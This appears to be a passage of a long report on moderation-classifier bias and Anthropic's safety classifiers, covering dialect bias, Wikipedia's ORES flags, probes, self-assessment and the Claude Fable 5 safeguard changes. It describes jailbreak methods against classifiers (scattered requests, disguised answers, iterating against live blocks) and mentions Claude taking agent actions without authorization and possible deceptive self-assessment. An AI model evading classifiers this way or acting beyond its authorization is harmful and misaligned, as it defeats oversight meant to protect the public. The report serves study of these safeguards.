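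### When a filter changes the subject

A biased classifier can also do harm without refusing anything. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2, an early language model, less toxic. Three changed how the model chose its words. The fourth, a filter, had the model write ten continuations of a text and returned the one that a classifier scored as least toxic. All four relied on labelled news comments.

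For the first three methods, the researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority groups. Without another method, whose strength was adjustable, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. With that method at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. The African American English tweets were versions of the White-aligned ones, so a difference in subject matter can't explain the gap.

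The filter didn't change the model's perplexity because it only chose among finished texts. Crowdworkers compared all four methods with the original GPT-2 by judging their continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect. Every method reduced toxicity, but the quality of the writing was consistently lower for African American English. The largest difference was in how well the text stayed on topic.

GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about today's chatbots. But the filter worked much like Redwood's, which also replaced a rejected draft with another. A user who gets a slightly irrelevant answer instead of a refusal can't tell that a filter intervened, so they have no reason to complain about it.

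### Commercial moderation services

More recent services still make different mistakes for different groups. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024. On one dataset of online comments, they measured how often each service flagged a harmless comment. They also calculated the chance that the service would score a hateful comment above a harmless one, where 50% is no better than guessing. For each group in the table, half of the test comments were about that group and half came from the whole dataset.

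| Service | Harmless comments flagged, all groups | Women | Black people | LGBTQIA+ people | Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 95% | 86% | 85% | 89% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 61% | 66% | 60% | 57% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 73% | 58% | 60% | 63% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 79% | 73% | 72% | 74% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 94% | 87% | 86% | 89% |

Four of the five services ranked comments about women more accurately than comments about any of the other three groups. These scores don't show whether the extra mistakes were wrongful flags or misses, and the paper gives only a few false-positive rates by group. The highest was Google's, at up to 99%. On a partly machine-written dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

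The audit grouped texts by the people they are about, whereas Sap and colleagues grouped tweets by the writer's dialect. The two groupings can overlap, since people often write about their own group, but the audit didn't directly test how the services treat dialects. In a sample of wrongly flagged texts, the researchers attributed 7% of OpenAI's mistakes to dialect and 10% to slurs that the targeted group uses about itself.

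Hartmann and colleagues treated the datasets' labels as correct but kept only texts on which at least three annotators agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out many cases on which people disagree. Even so, when the researchers reread OpenAI's supposed false positives, they judged 10% to be hateful and were unsure about another 13%.

A second test avoided this problem by comparing pairs of sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned, such as "gay" and "straight". A fair classifier should give both about the same score, however "offensive" is defined. On harmless sentences, every service tended to give higher hate scores to the versions about LGBTQIA+ people. The word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, but "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. Not every minority was affected, since most services scored sentences about Latino people slightly lower than the same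 sentences about white people. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall. Its synthetic sentences about groups and objects may have helped, but the audit isn't enough to confirm that.

The services also often missed hate speech about disabled, Asian and Latino people, and hate speech without slurs. On the partly machine-written dataset, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of harmless texts but missed 75.4% of hateful ones. Changing a single threshold for all groups can't fix both missed hate speech and wrongly blocked text, because lowering it would catch more hate against one group while blocking more harmless writing about another.

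### When members of a group disagree

Reclaimed slurs are hard to classify because the same word can express friendship or contempt. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts containing one of three slurs used against Black people, LGBTQIA+ people or women. Six to nine members of the relevant group judged each post.

The annotators barely agreed. On a scale that works like Cohen's kappa, their average agreement was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against LGBTQIA+ people and 0.06 for the n-word. Choosing annotators from the affected group therefore doesn't determine the correct label.

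Their answers also depended on who they imagined had written the post. Chance and colleagues compared each post's Perspective score with the share of annotators who wanted a moderation system to report it. For posts with the n-word, the two differed by an average of 14 percentage points when Black annotators assumed that the author wasn't Black, and by 42 points when they assumed that the author was. A classifier that receives only the text can't reliably determine whether the author is Black.

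*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested newer systems on the same posts, treating the annotators' majority vote as correct. No system agreed well with the majority, and on the n-word almost all did worse than chance. But the annotators hardly agreed with each other on those posts, which weakens this evidence because a different panel might have produced a different majority.

Regardless of who was right, WildGuard, an open guard model, hardly distinguished between posts with reclaimed slurs and hateful posts. It flagged all of the former and almost all of the latter. Its developers designed it mainly for conversations with chatbots, so it may do better on those than on isolated social media posts.

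The researchers also changed the written policy of ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, to say that reclaimed slurs are allowed. The average probability of a violation that the model assigned fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for hateful ones. Its decisions moved closer to the majority's, but mostly because it became more lenient towards everything. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard couldn't take such instructions in this test, so an operator would probably have to retrain them to change how they treat reclaimed slurs.

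### Other dialects and languages

The size and even the direction of the bias vary between classifiers, so an operator can't assume that a dialect gap found in one filter will appear in another. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators on prompts in five English dialects. One filter's rate of blocking harmless prompts was 28.29 percentage points higher for those in Chicano English, a dialect spoken by many Mexican Americans. Another flagged harmful prompts 18.75 percentage points more often when they were in African American English, while a third was slightly worse at catching harmful prompts in dialect.

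Differences between languages can be larger still. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a paper by the developers of a competing product, gives WildGuard an F1 score of 93.9 on English prompts and 17.3 on Arabic ones. PolyGuard, a multilingual model, scored 91.2 on English and 84.9 on Arabic. These figures don't show whether Arabic speakers would face more wrongful blocks or less protection. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which tests guard models on African languages, also found that they score highest in English.

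### How Wikipedia trained its edit classifier

These tests each examine a classifier at one point in time. On Wikipedia, researchers could also see how a classifier's flags changed people's later decisions. Wikipedia's ORES system gave every edit a score from 0 to 1, the estimated probability that the edit was damaging, and volunteers used the scores to decide which edits to check. They could revert edits they judged harmful, restoring the earlier version of the page.

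TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020) report in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* that volunteers labelled some edits by hand, using an interface that hid information about who had made them, and that the developers added edits by established editors, which they assumed were harmless. Hiding information about the editor guards against prejudice towards newcomers, but the developers' assumption may introduce it, because an established editor's damaging edit is labelled harmless in the training data.

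ORES was biased against people without an account, whom Wikipedia identifies only by their internet address. Compared with the hand labels, it overestimated how often these people's edits were damaging. It also had a smaller bias against registered editors without a user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile, which newcomers often lack. The study doesn't establish what caused either bias.

The version of ORES in this study didn't train on reverts, although they, like approval clicks in Claude Code, would have been much easier to collect as labels. Its flags could change which edits people reverted, but those reverts didn't become labels for the next version, so this part of the feedback loop was open.

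### Just above and just below the threshold

Wikipedia showed a coloured flag beside an edit whose score passed one of three thresholds, labelled "maybe damaging", "likely damaging" and "very likely damaging". Edits just above a threshold are almost the same, on average, as edits just below it, so if people revert those above much more often, the flag is probably the reason. TeBlunthuis and colleagues therefore compared edits scoring within 0.03 of a threshold in 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020.

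Flagging an edit made people much more likely to revert it. On English Wikipedia, people reverted about 6% of edits just below the lowest threshold and 17% of those just above it. At the middle threshold, the share rose from 25% to 47%. The effect differed between groups of editors.

| Threshold | Group | Reverted just below | Reverted just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | Unregistered editors | 13.5% | 19.2% |
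| Maybe damaging | Registered editors | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | Unregistered editors | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | Registered editors | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered, with a user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

The flags narrowed the gap in revert rates between unregistered and registered editors from 8.9 percentage points to 4.9 at the lowest threshold and from 18 to 5.7 at the middle one. A flag made reverts more likely for everyone, but the increase was larger for registered editors. This is probably because people were already watching unregistered editors closely, so the flags mainly drew attention to similar edits by registered editors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

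At the highest threshold, the effect reversed, and a flag raised the odds of a revert slightly more for unregistered editors. The evidence there is weaker because bots in some language editions automatically reverted edits with such high scores.

For registered editors without a user page, the flags widened the gap from 1.6 to 10.7 points at the lowest threshold, with no clear difference at the other two thresholds. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that people may not have been singling out these editors to begin with. In that case, the flags would have had little human bias to replace, and ORES's own bias would have widened the gap.

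The researchers judged whether reverts were fair by counting how often a third person undid one. Among reverts of unregistered editors on English Wikipedia, this share fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the middle threshold and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the highest. It did not clearly change at the lowest threshold or for editors without a user page. The small drop suggests that flags led to slightly better decisions about unregistered editors. However, a flag may discourage a third person from restoring an edit, and this measure counts a wrongful revert as fair if nobody notices it.

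### What a classifier trained on reverts would learn

The same figures give a rough idea of what would happen if Wikipedia trained its filter on reverts, treating each one as a reject label. People reverted unregistered editors 2.9 times as often as registered ones just below the lowest threshold, but only 1.3 times as often just above it. The flags would therefore weaken the bias against unregistered editors in the next training set. But they would strengthen the bias against editors without a user page, because the ratio between their revert rate and that of editors with one rises from 1.4 to 2.4.

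The old threshold would also affect the next classifier's training labels. An edit scored just below the threshold would have a 6% chance of a reject label, while a nearly identical edit scored just above it would have a 17% chance. If ORES had scored a harmless edit above the threshold because its author was new, the flag would make a reject label more likely, and the new classifier would be trained on that label as if it confirmed the score.

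The researchers didn't retrain anything, so these are projections from one round of decisions. If they hold, the same flags could weaken one inherited bias and amplify another.

### How far Wikipedia resembles automatic blocking

A flagged edit stays on the page until somebody reverts it, and anyone can look up a reverted edit and restore it. About a fifth of the edits just above the highest threshold survived, whereas a blocking classifier with the same threshold would have stopped all of them. People also reverted many edits that ORES hadn't flagged. Wikipedia therefore has human decisions on both sides of every threshold, which developers can use to find the classifier's mistakes. A system that blocks responses automatically normally gets human decisions only on the responses it lets through.

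The reason the flags narrowed the gap for unregistered editors may not apply to automatic blocking either. On Wikipedia, the flags partly replaced the judgement of people who seem to have been more biased than ORES. A blocking classifier makes the decision alone, so there is no human bias for it to reduce. It treats responses with the same score alike, but if it gives one dialect higher scores, it will block more responses in that dialect, with no person to overrule it.

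The Wikipedia result is a better guide to cases where a company sends flagged conversations to human reviewers. If the reviewers already distrust certain users, a flag that is less biased than they are could lead them to treat users more evenly. ClueBot NG, a program that removes vandalism from Wikipedia without human review, is closer to automatic blocking, but the study left out edits by bots and didn't measure ClueBot NG's effect on different groups.

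### Has anyone measured the loop?

No published study appears to have measured such a loop around a deployed language model over several rounds of retraining. Companies that regularly retrain their classifiers may have the data to do so. Feedback loops could plausibly make dialect bias in chatbot filters worse, but this is unproven.

The policing model and the experiments by Taori and Hashimoto show that a feedback loop can amplify bias, but a loop can also reduce it. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) simulated a system that recommends content to two groups of users. When the system learned more about users' interests from their reactions, an initial error about one group gradually disappeared. When it retrained on the data it had collected, the data soon represented one group well but took much longer to represent the other. A third kind of loop introduced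 new errors for both groups.

An operator could test whether the feedback loop widens the gap between dialects in a real chatbot by keeping a fixed set of replies in several dialects, each judged harmless by speakers of that dialect. After each retraining, the operator would measure how often the classifier blocked the replies in each dialect. The operator would also train a second classifier on a random sample of all responses, including blocked ones, labeled by the same reviewers. If the gap between dialects grew only in the first classifier, the loop would be the likely cause. If it grew equally in both, the operator should look for a change in the reviewers or the traffic.

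## Anthropic's classifiers, from written rules to the Claude Fable 5 updates

Training data from clicks, complaints and hired labellers all reflects people's habits. Anthropic relies much less on these sources for the classifiers that guard its Claude models, and trains those classifiers mainly on invented examples. The company writes a list of rules, called a constitution, and uses it to generate conversations that the classifier should allow or block. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly restricted group under the treaty that bans chemical weapons.

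Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers learn written rules from examples during training. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode also follows written rules, but it reads them each time it judges an action.

### Why invented examples help, and where they go wrong

Invented examples supply the missing labels. If the constitution allows advice on household safety, a model can write a thousand replies about mixing cleaning products and label them all "accept", even if the current classifier blocks every such reply. Rare harms are as easy to cover as common ones, and nobody has to read users' private conversations. When the policy changes, the developer can edit the rules and generate a new training set instead of searching for old labels that are now wrong.

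A bad rule, though, causes systematic labeling errors. Suppose a rule forbids detailed help with toxins and has no exception for medicine. Every generated example about snake venom would then get a reject label, including questions about the blood pressure drug captopril. Anthropic points out that scientists developed captopril by isolating toxic components of venom.

Invented conversations also differ from real ones. A request written to illustrate a rule is probably tidier than one from a user who pastes in half a lab report and asks what it means. OpenAI's moderation classifier got worse when the company added unchecked synthetic texts to its training data. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's second generation of classifiers and suggests improving them in future with training data closer to live traffic.

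A language model also won't reliably invent attacks that nobody has used before, so Anthropic gets these from red-teaming. Cunningham and colleagues ran some of their tests only on exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never gone into training, so other red-teamers' work presumably had. The feedback loop remains, but its new information comes more from attackers and the people who write the rules than from users' clicks.

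In Anthropic's tests, the first generation of these classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

### Judging the answer together with the question

The first generation used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the response without seeing the prompt. Further testing turned up two kinds of attack that exploited this. One scattered a forbidden request among harmless material. The other had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt. Such tricks also make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Because the two results differed so much, the researchers worried that attackers could find a disguise that lowers accuracy even less.

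Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It reads the prompt, then keeps checking the response against the prompt as the model writes. They found that the existing prompt classifier could do this well without special training.

The researchers then offered bounties of up to $35,000 to people who could get the guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They considered the system to have seriously failed if an attack got more than five answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Another model graded the answers.

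| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per 100,000 attempts | Live requests refused | Computing cost (first generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

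The exchange classifier's failure rate was less than half that of the older system, but two failures are too few to be conclusive. If the two systems were equally robust, the newer one would still have had two failures or fewer about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had eight failures in 993,000 attempts. Chance alone would produce a result that good only about 4% of the time. This calculation treats failures as independent, but one person's successful trick may lead to several. The researchers also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions between campaigns.

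### Two stages and a probe

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the system it replaced. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front of it that passed on only the exchanges that looked suspicious. As in Claude Code's auto mode, the first stage can have many false positives because a flag only leads to a second check.

The first stage of the final system is a probe, a very small classifier that takes as input the internal activations of the model writing the response. Activations are the numbers a model computes while producing each token (a word or part of a word), so the probe reuses work the model has already done. At each token, the probe multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds the results to get a score $z$. A positive score means that harm is more likely than not. The system averages scores over neighbouring tokens so that one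 odd word doesn't set off the classifier.

Training the probe raises a problem with labels. Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge a response before it is finished. Two responses may open with the same harmless paragraph and only later diverge, one into a recipe for a weapon. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, since half of the exchanges that begin this way carry a reject label. Zhu and colleagues created similar errors when they gave every piece of a long conversation the label of the whole. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the token at position $t$ a weight that depends on its averaged score $\bar{z}_t$:

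$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

They set $\tau$ to 1. A token with a score of 2 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4, so the harmless opening hardly affects training. The weighting also penalizes confident false alarms heavily, which is useful because a single flag stops the rest of the response.

If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

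$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2, which is an 88% probability of harm, and the classifier gives it −3, or 5%. The combined score is −0.25, or 44%. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In a test on about 7,000 red-team exchanges, their scores were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers. They aren't fully independent, however, because the probe learned from another Constitutional Classifier's labels.

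### How often the new system refuses

In December 2025 the final system scored a month of live traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic compares this with the 0.38% reported for the first generation, a drop of 87%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the first-generation system refused only 0.073% of live requests when they measured it. By that comparison, the drop is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

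These figures also don't show how many refusals were mistakes. Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless requests, but the paper defines it as the share of all requests that were refused, so some of the 500 refusals may have been correct.

The average refusal rate over all traffic is also a poor measure of how often the classifier refuses the people most likely to encounter it. To compare systems, the researchers generally set thresholds so that each classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT that probably includes few working chemists. At that setting, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, so a scientist could face many more refusals than the average user without changing the average much.

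### The experts outside the bounty programme

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and its one serious failure took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which in this test meant a single method that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Red-teamers found four such jailbreaks in the first-generation system and one in the exchange classifier.

The bounty programme didn't find a universal jailbreak against the two-stage cascade either. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The paper doesn't report whether the same experts tried again on the final system, after the probe was added. The lack of a universal jailbreak is therefore good evidence that the final system resists people working for a bounty, but much weaker evidence that it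 would resist a well-equipped team with months to work on it.

The researchers found that some gaps came from bugs in the surrounding software rather than from the classifier's training. These bugs could work as jailbreaks because a classifier can't block an exchange that never reaches it.

### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic gave only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. Over the following months, Anthropic announced changes to Fable 5's classifiers, and the announcements show what prompted each one.

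| Date in 2026 | What prompted the decision | What Anthropic did | What it accepted in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fear of misuse of a more capable model | Launched with a very wide safety margin | Many more wrongful blocks |
| 30 June | A reported bypass, followed by export controls | Retrained the cybersecurity classifier | More wrongful blocks in routine coding |
| 7 August | Known over-blocking, and experts' comments on new rules | Rewrote the biology rules and retrained | A possible rise in misses |
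| 30 November | An internal finding that the misuse classifiers were too weak | Announced a pause in general releases | No general access to the new models |

The safety margin is the range of probably harmless requests that a classifier is designed to block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, which means the threshold for blocking is very low.

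This margin protects against small jailbreaks. Suppose harmful requests score at least 0.6, and an attacker finds a wording that lowers any score by 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, a harmful request that scored 0.6 now scores 0.4 and gets through. With a threshold of 0.2, the same trick lets through only requests that originally scored between 0.2 and 0.4, most of which are harmless, so the attacker gains little. The drawback is that the lower threshold blocks those harmless requests for everyone else.

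In a later post on the cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic divides requests into four groups. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work, such as penetration testing, in which professionals break into a system to find its weaknesses. They are meant to allow most low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools can find, but they still block "a large fraction" of it. They aren't meant to block ordinary tasks such as debugging, but sometimes do.

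Penetration testers and criminals may make identical requests. Anthropic writes that the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorization, which a classifier can't determine from the text. A hate-speech filter has the same problem when it can't tell who used a reclaimed slur. More labelled examples won't solve this, so Anthropic plans to keep blocking these requests until it can limit access to people it has vetted.

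Users' more basic complaint at launch was that they couldn't tell when the classifier had acted. According to the website Tech Jack Solutions, flagged sessions at first got weaker answers without any notice, so developers had nothing to log and no basis for complaining to Anthropic. The site reports that from 11 June, flagged requests went openly to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, and developers' software received a reason code. The site is weak evidence of how widespread the objection was. But a silent downgrade would have made complaints useless as a signal about the classifier, just as BlenderBot 3's abrupt changes of subject did, because users would have thought the model was just performing badly.

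### The reported bypass and the export controls

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, barring foreign nationals from accessing them. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

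The company then trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in the report, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The 99% figure is for one technique, so it doesn't show how well the new classifier handles a different one. Correcting Road Runner's labels similarly gave little information about the next place where the bird might die. Anthropic also acknowledged that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. Even an extra 0.1% of ten million coding requests wrongly flagged would mean 10,000 more wrongful blocks.

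By Anthropic's account, those extra blocks added little safety. Every less capable model it tested, including one as small as Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. The company described the activity as routine defensive work that fell within its safety margin. It later proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, with the lowest rating for any technique that takes an attacker no further than existing tools. The Amazon technique would probably have rated at or near the bottom. But Anthropic designed the scale and had a commercial reason to play down the incident. Its account doesn't include the government's reasons for considering the incident more serious.

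The episode shows how reported jailbreaks can shape a classifier. These reports are valuable because they reveal what the classifier failed to block, which users' complaints almost never do, and Anthropic has since opened a programme for security researchers to submit more. However, each report shows only where the classifier is too lenient. If a company responds to every report by blocking more, the classifier will become steadily stricter unless something counteracts this, and it may end up stricter than anyone intended.

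### The August rewrite of the biology rules

Anthropic instead loosened the biology classifier, which had blocked almost everything at launch. It defended the launch block by arguing that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. On 7 August it announced that it had written new rules, generated new training data from them and retrained the classifier. It said these changes cut the number of blocked biology requests, which by then fell back to Claude Opus 5, by about 85% in its tests.

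The company had expected these false positives and didn't need complaints to find them, but it still invited users to keep sending feedback. Raising the threshold would have let through more requests of every kind, including dangerous ones that scored just above the old limit. Rewriting the rules to distinguish reading a blood test from growing a virus can reduce wrongful blocks without the same increase in misses.

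It's hard to judge whether it did so here. Anthropic writes that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful requests and on research that could be used for good or harm, but doesn't give miss rates from before and after the change. A fallback can also be a correct decision rather than a false positive. If the old classifier produced 1,000 fallbacks, the new one would produce about 150, but Anthropic doesn't say what share of either was correct. Since the old classifier blocked nearly everything in biology, most of the 850 requests that no longer trigger a fallback were probably harmless.

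Patients, students and doctors should see far fewer fallbacks, but researchers in virology, toxicology and molecular design still get the weaker model. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Its answer for these researchers, as for penetration testers, is separate access once it has checked their identity and purpose.

Blocking a request at the prompt is harder to check than withholding a reply, because Fable 5 never writes an answer for a reviewer to judge. The reviewer can read the question and Opus 5's reply, but those don't show whether Fable 5 would have said something dangerous. To find out, Anthropic would have to generate Fable 5's answer privately.

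### A second look at the traffic

Since June 2026, Anthropic has also used Claude's own assessments to look for the misses that users don't report. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. After Claude responds, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation.

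The check needs little extra computing because it reuses results still in memory from when the model processed the conversation. According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the increase is under 2% and users don't see the assessments.

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger model, working from written instructions, had flagged as potentially harmful. For high-priority conversations, the figure was 94%. The false-positive rate was 1%. The stronger model's labels are the ground truth for all three figures, so a harmful conversation that neither model flagged doesn't count as a miss.

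A false-positive rate of 1% would be far too high for blocking. If the stronger model flagged 1,000 conversations in a million, self-assessment would catch 780 of them and flag about 9,990 others, so only 7% of its flags would be correct. Anthropic handles this by looking for repeated flags. According to 凤凰网, it groups each day's flags by organization and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to its safety team.

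Grouping works well when errors are independent, but they seldom are. If each of an account's 20 harmless conversations in a day had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the account would get three or more flags about once in a thousand days, while an account with 20 harmful conversations would almost certainly get at least three. But someone who spends the day on legitimate security research has 20 similar conversations, and if the model misjudges one, it may misjudge most of them. Anthropic can tell the model in advance that a particular project is authorized, but this helps only the researchers Anthropic knows about.

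### What self-assessment found

Zhang and colleagues report that the method revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. 凤凰网 lists several examples. One customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, the company traced a group using Claude Code to automate scams in which criminals win victims' trust before taking their money. Some flags were for actions that Claude itself had taken as an agent without any user's authorization.

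Specialized classifiers had, unsurprisingly, missed some of this, because a classifier trained on one list of harms isn't trained to flag others, however accurate it is on its own list. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, for example, don't cover fraud unless it involves malware or something similar. Self-assessment, by contrast, draws on everything the model has learned.

Anthropic tested this by removing all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data for self-assessment. The model still caught nearly as large a share of these conversations, including more than 80% of those involving fraud. This is a fairly strong held-out result, though the model had certainly read about fraud during its earlier training. Model size also made a large difference. At the same false-positive rate, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%.

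When Anthropic used self-assessment as a live filter, blocking responses immediately, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. Attackers learned from each block which wording had failed and kept changing it until something worked, much as the Road Runner agent learned from its penalties. Assessing conversations silently keeps this feedback from attackers, but it also means honest users can't contest being flagged, because they don't know the model has flagged them.

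Zhang and colleagues add that self-assessment has helped improve their other classifiers. It can reveal misses that no one complains about, so developers can use that evidence to improve the next version. People still have to check the flags before using them as labels, since most may be wrong.

### Can a model judge itself?

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the method relies on a model to report on an answer it has just given. A small separate classifier may understand less, but it didn't take part in the conversation that persuaded the main model to cooperate. If a jailbreak has convinced Claude that it is helping a novelist, Claude may assess the conversation that way. O'Shei also notes that business customers who rely on the provider's assessment get no independent check.

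The objection is right about the weak point, and the 78% and 94% figures don't refute it because they are averages over conversations, most of which probably contained no sophisticated jailbreak. The poor result in live blocking suggests that determined attackers can often get past the assessment when they see the outcome. But answering a request and judging it are different tasks, and the scam and abuse cases show that Claude does flag conversations in which harm took place. Self-assessment is also an additional layer, so a separate classifier may still catch a jailbreak that gets past it.

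Two other dependencies are harder to remove. Claude learned to write its assessments from examples by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and will tend to miss the same things that model misses. If a future model were deliberately deceiving its users, its assessments could be deceptive too. The method is therefore better suited to detecting misuse by users than deception by Claude.

### The November pause

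On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) also reports the pause. On the same day, Anthropic announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei attributed this delay to a wish for higher standards, not to any particular incident.

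In June, Anthropic released a model with an imperfect classifier and blocked a great deal. In November it withheld its new models, an option it had rejected for Fable 5's biology safeguards. For the public, this has the same effect as setting the classifier's threshold to zero, so that it blocks every request. Withholding the models prevents the public from misusing them, but it also removes the ordinary traffic that would show where a new classifier goes wrong. Anthropic can replace some of that traffic with staff use, red-teaming and old conversations, but none of these will exactly match what the public would ask.

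Anthropic hasn't explained what its tests found or what standard the classifiers must reach. The classifiers may have missed too many attacks, or caught enough of them only by blocking too many harmless requests.

### What outsiders can't check

Almost every figure about these classifiers comes from Anthropic. The company publishes more detail than it has to, including long lists of what the cybersecurity classifiers should block, but readers can't work out error rates from those lists. Since Fable 5 now tells users when it falls back to another model, outsiders could send it harmless questions on many topics and count how many are blocked. They couldn't use the same method to count the dangerous requests the classifiers miss without trying to obtain dangerous answers. They also can't see the live traffic, which determines what share of blocks are correct.

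Official testing only partly fills the gap. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong", but this is the company's summary of their opinion. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which makes the case for an earlier set of safeguards, is public only with redactions. Some redactions are sensible, since the full version contains information that could help attackers. But it also contains proprietary information and preliminary analyses, and readers can't tell which of these a given redaction hides.

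The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant for internal use switched off the biology classifiers for about 50,000 contractors. The setting also switched off the logging of flagged conversations, so no reviewer saw them and the problem could stay hidden. Finding those conversations later meant going back to the raw transcripts. The public learned of the failure because Anthropic disclosed it.

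Amodei has called for evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies and, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), includes mandatory testing and auditing among the principles for a future law. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic has already given such access to METR, SecureBio and Accenture. With enough access, they could audit a sample of blocked and allowed conversations and publish error rates by topic and user group. For now, outside researchers can learn much more about open guard models, which anyone can download and attack.

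## Whether open guard models recognise new attacks and new kinds of harm

Open guard models are ready-made blocking classifiers, such as Llama Guard, WildGuard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. A developer who installs one relies on accept and reject labels that someone else collected earlier, so the model's usefulness depends on how it handles attacks and kinds of harm those labels didn't cover.

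Material can be new to a guard model in several ways. A user may reword a familiar harmful request, for instance by presenting it as market research. An attacker may invent a new disguise, such as a cipher, that could hide any request. Or the harm itself may be missing from the training data, as when a bank decides its chatbot mustn't help people gamble. A guard may handle one of these and fail at another, and readers can't tell which from a single published score.

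### Why published scores can be too high

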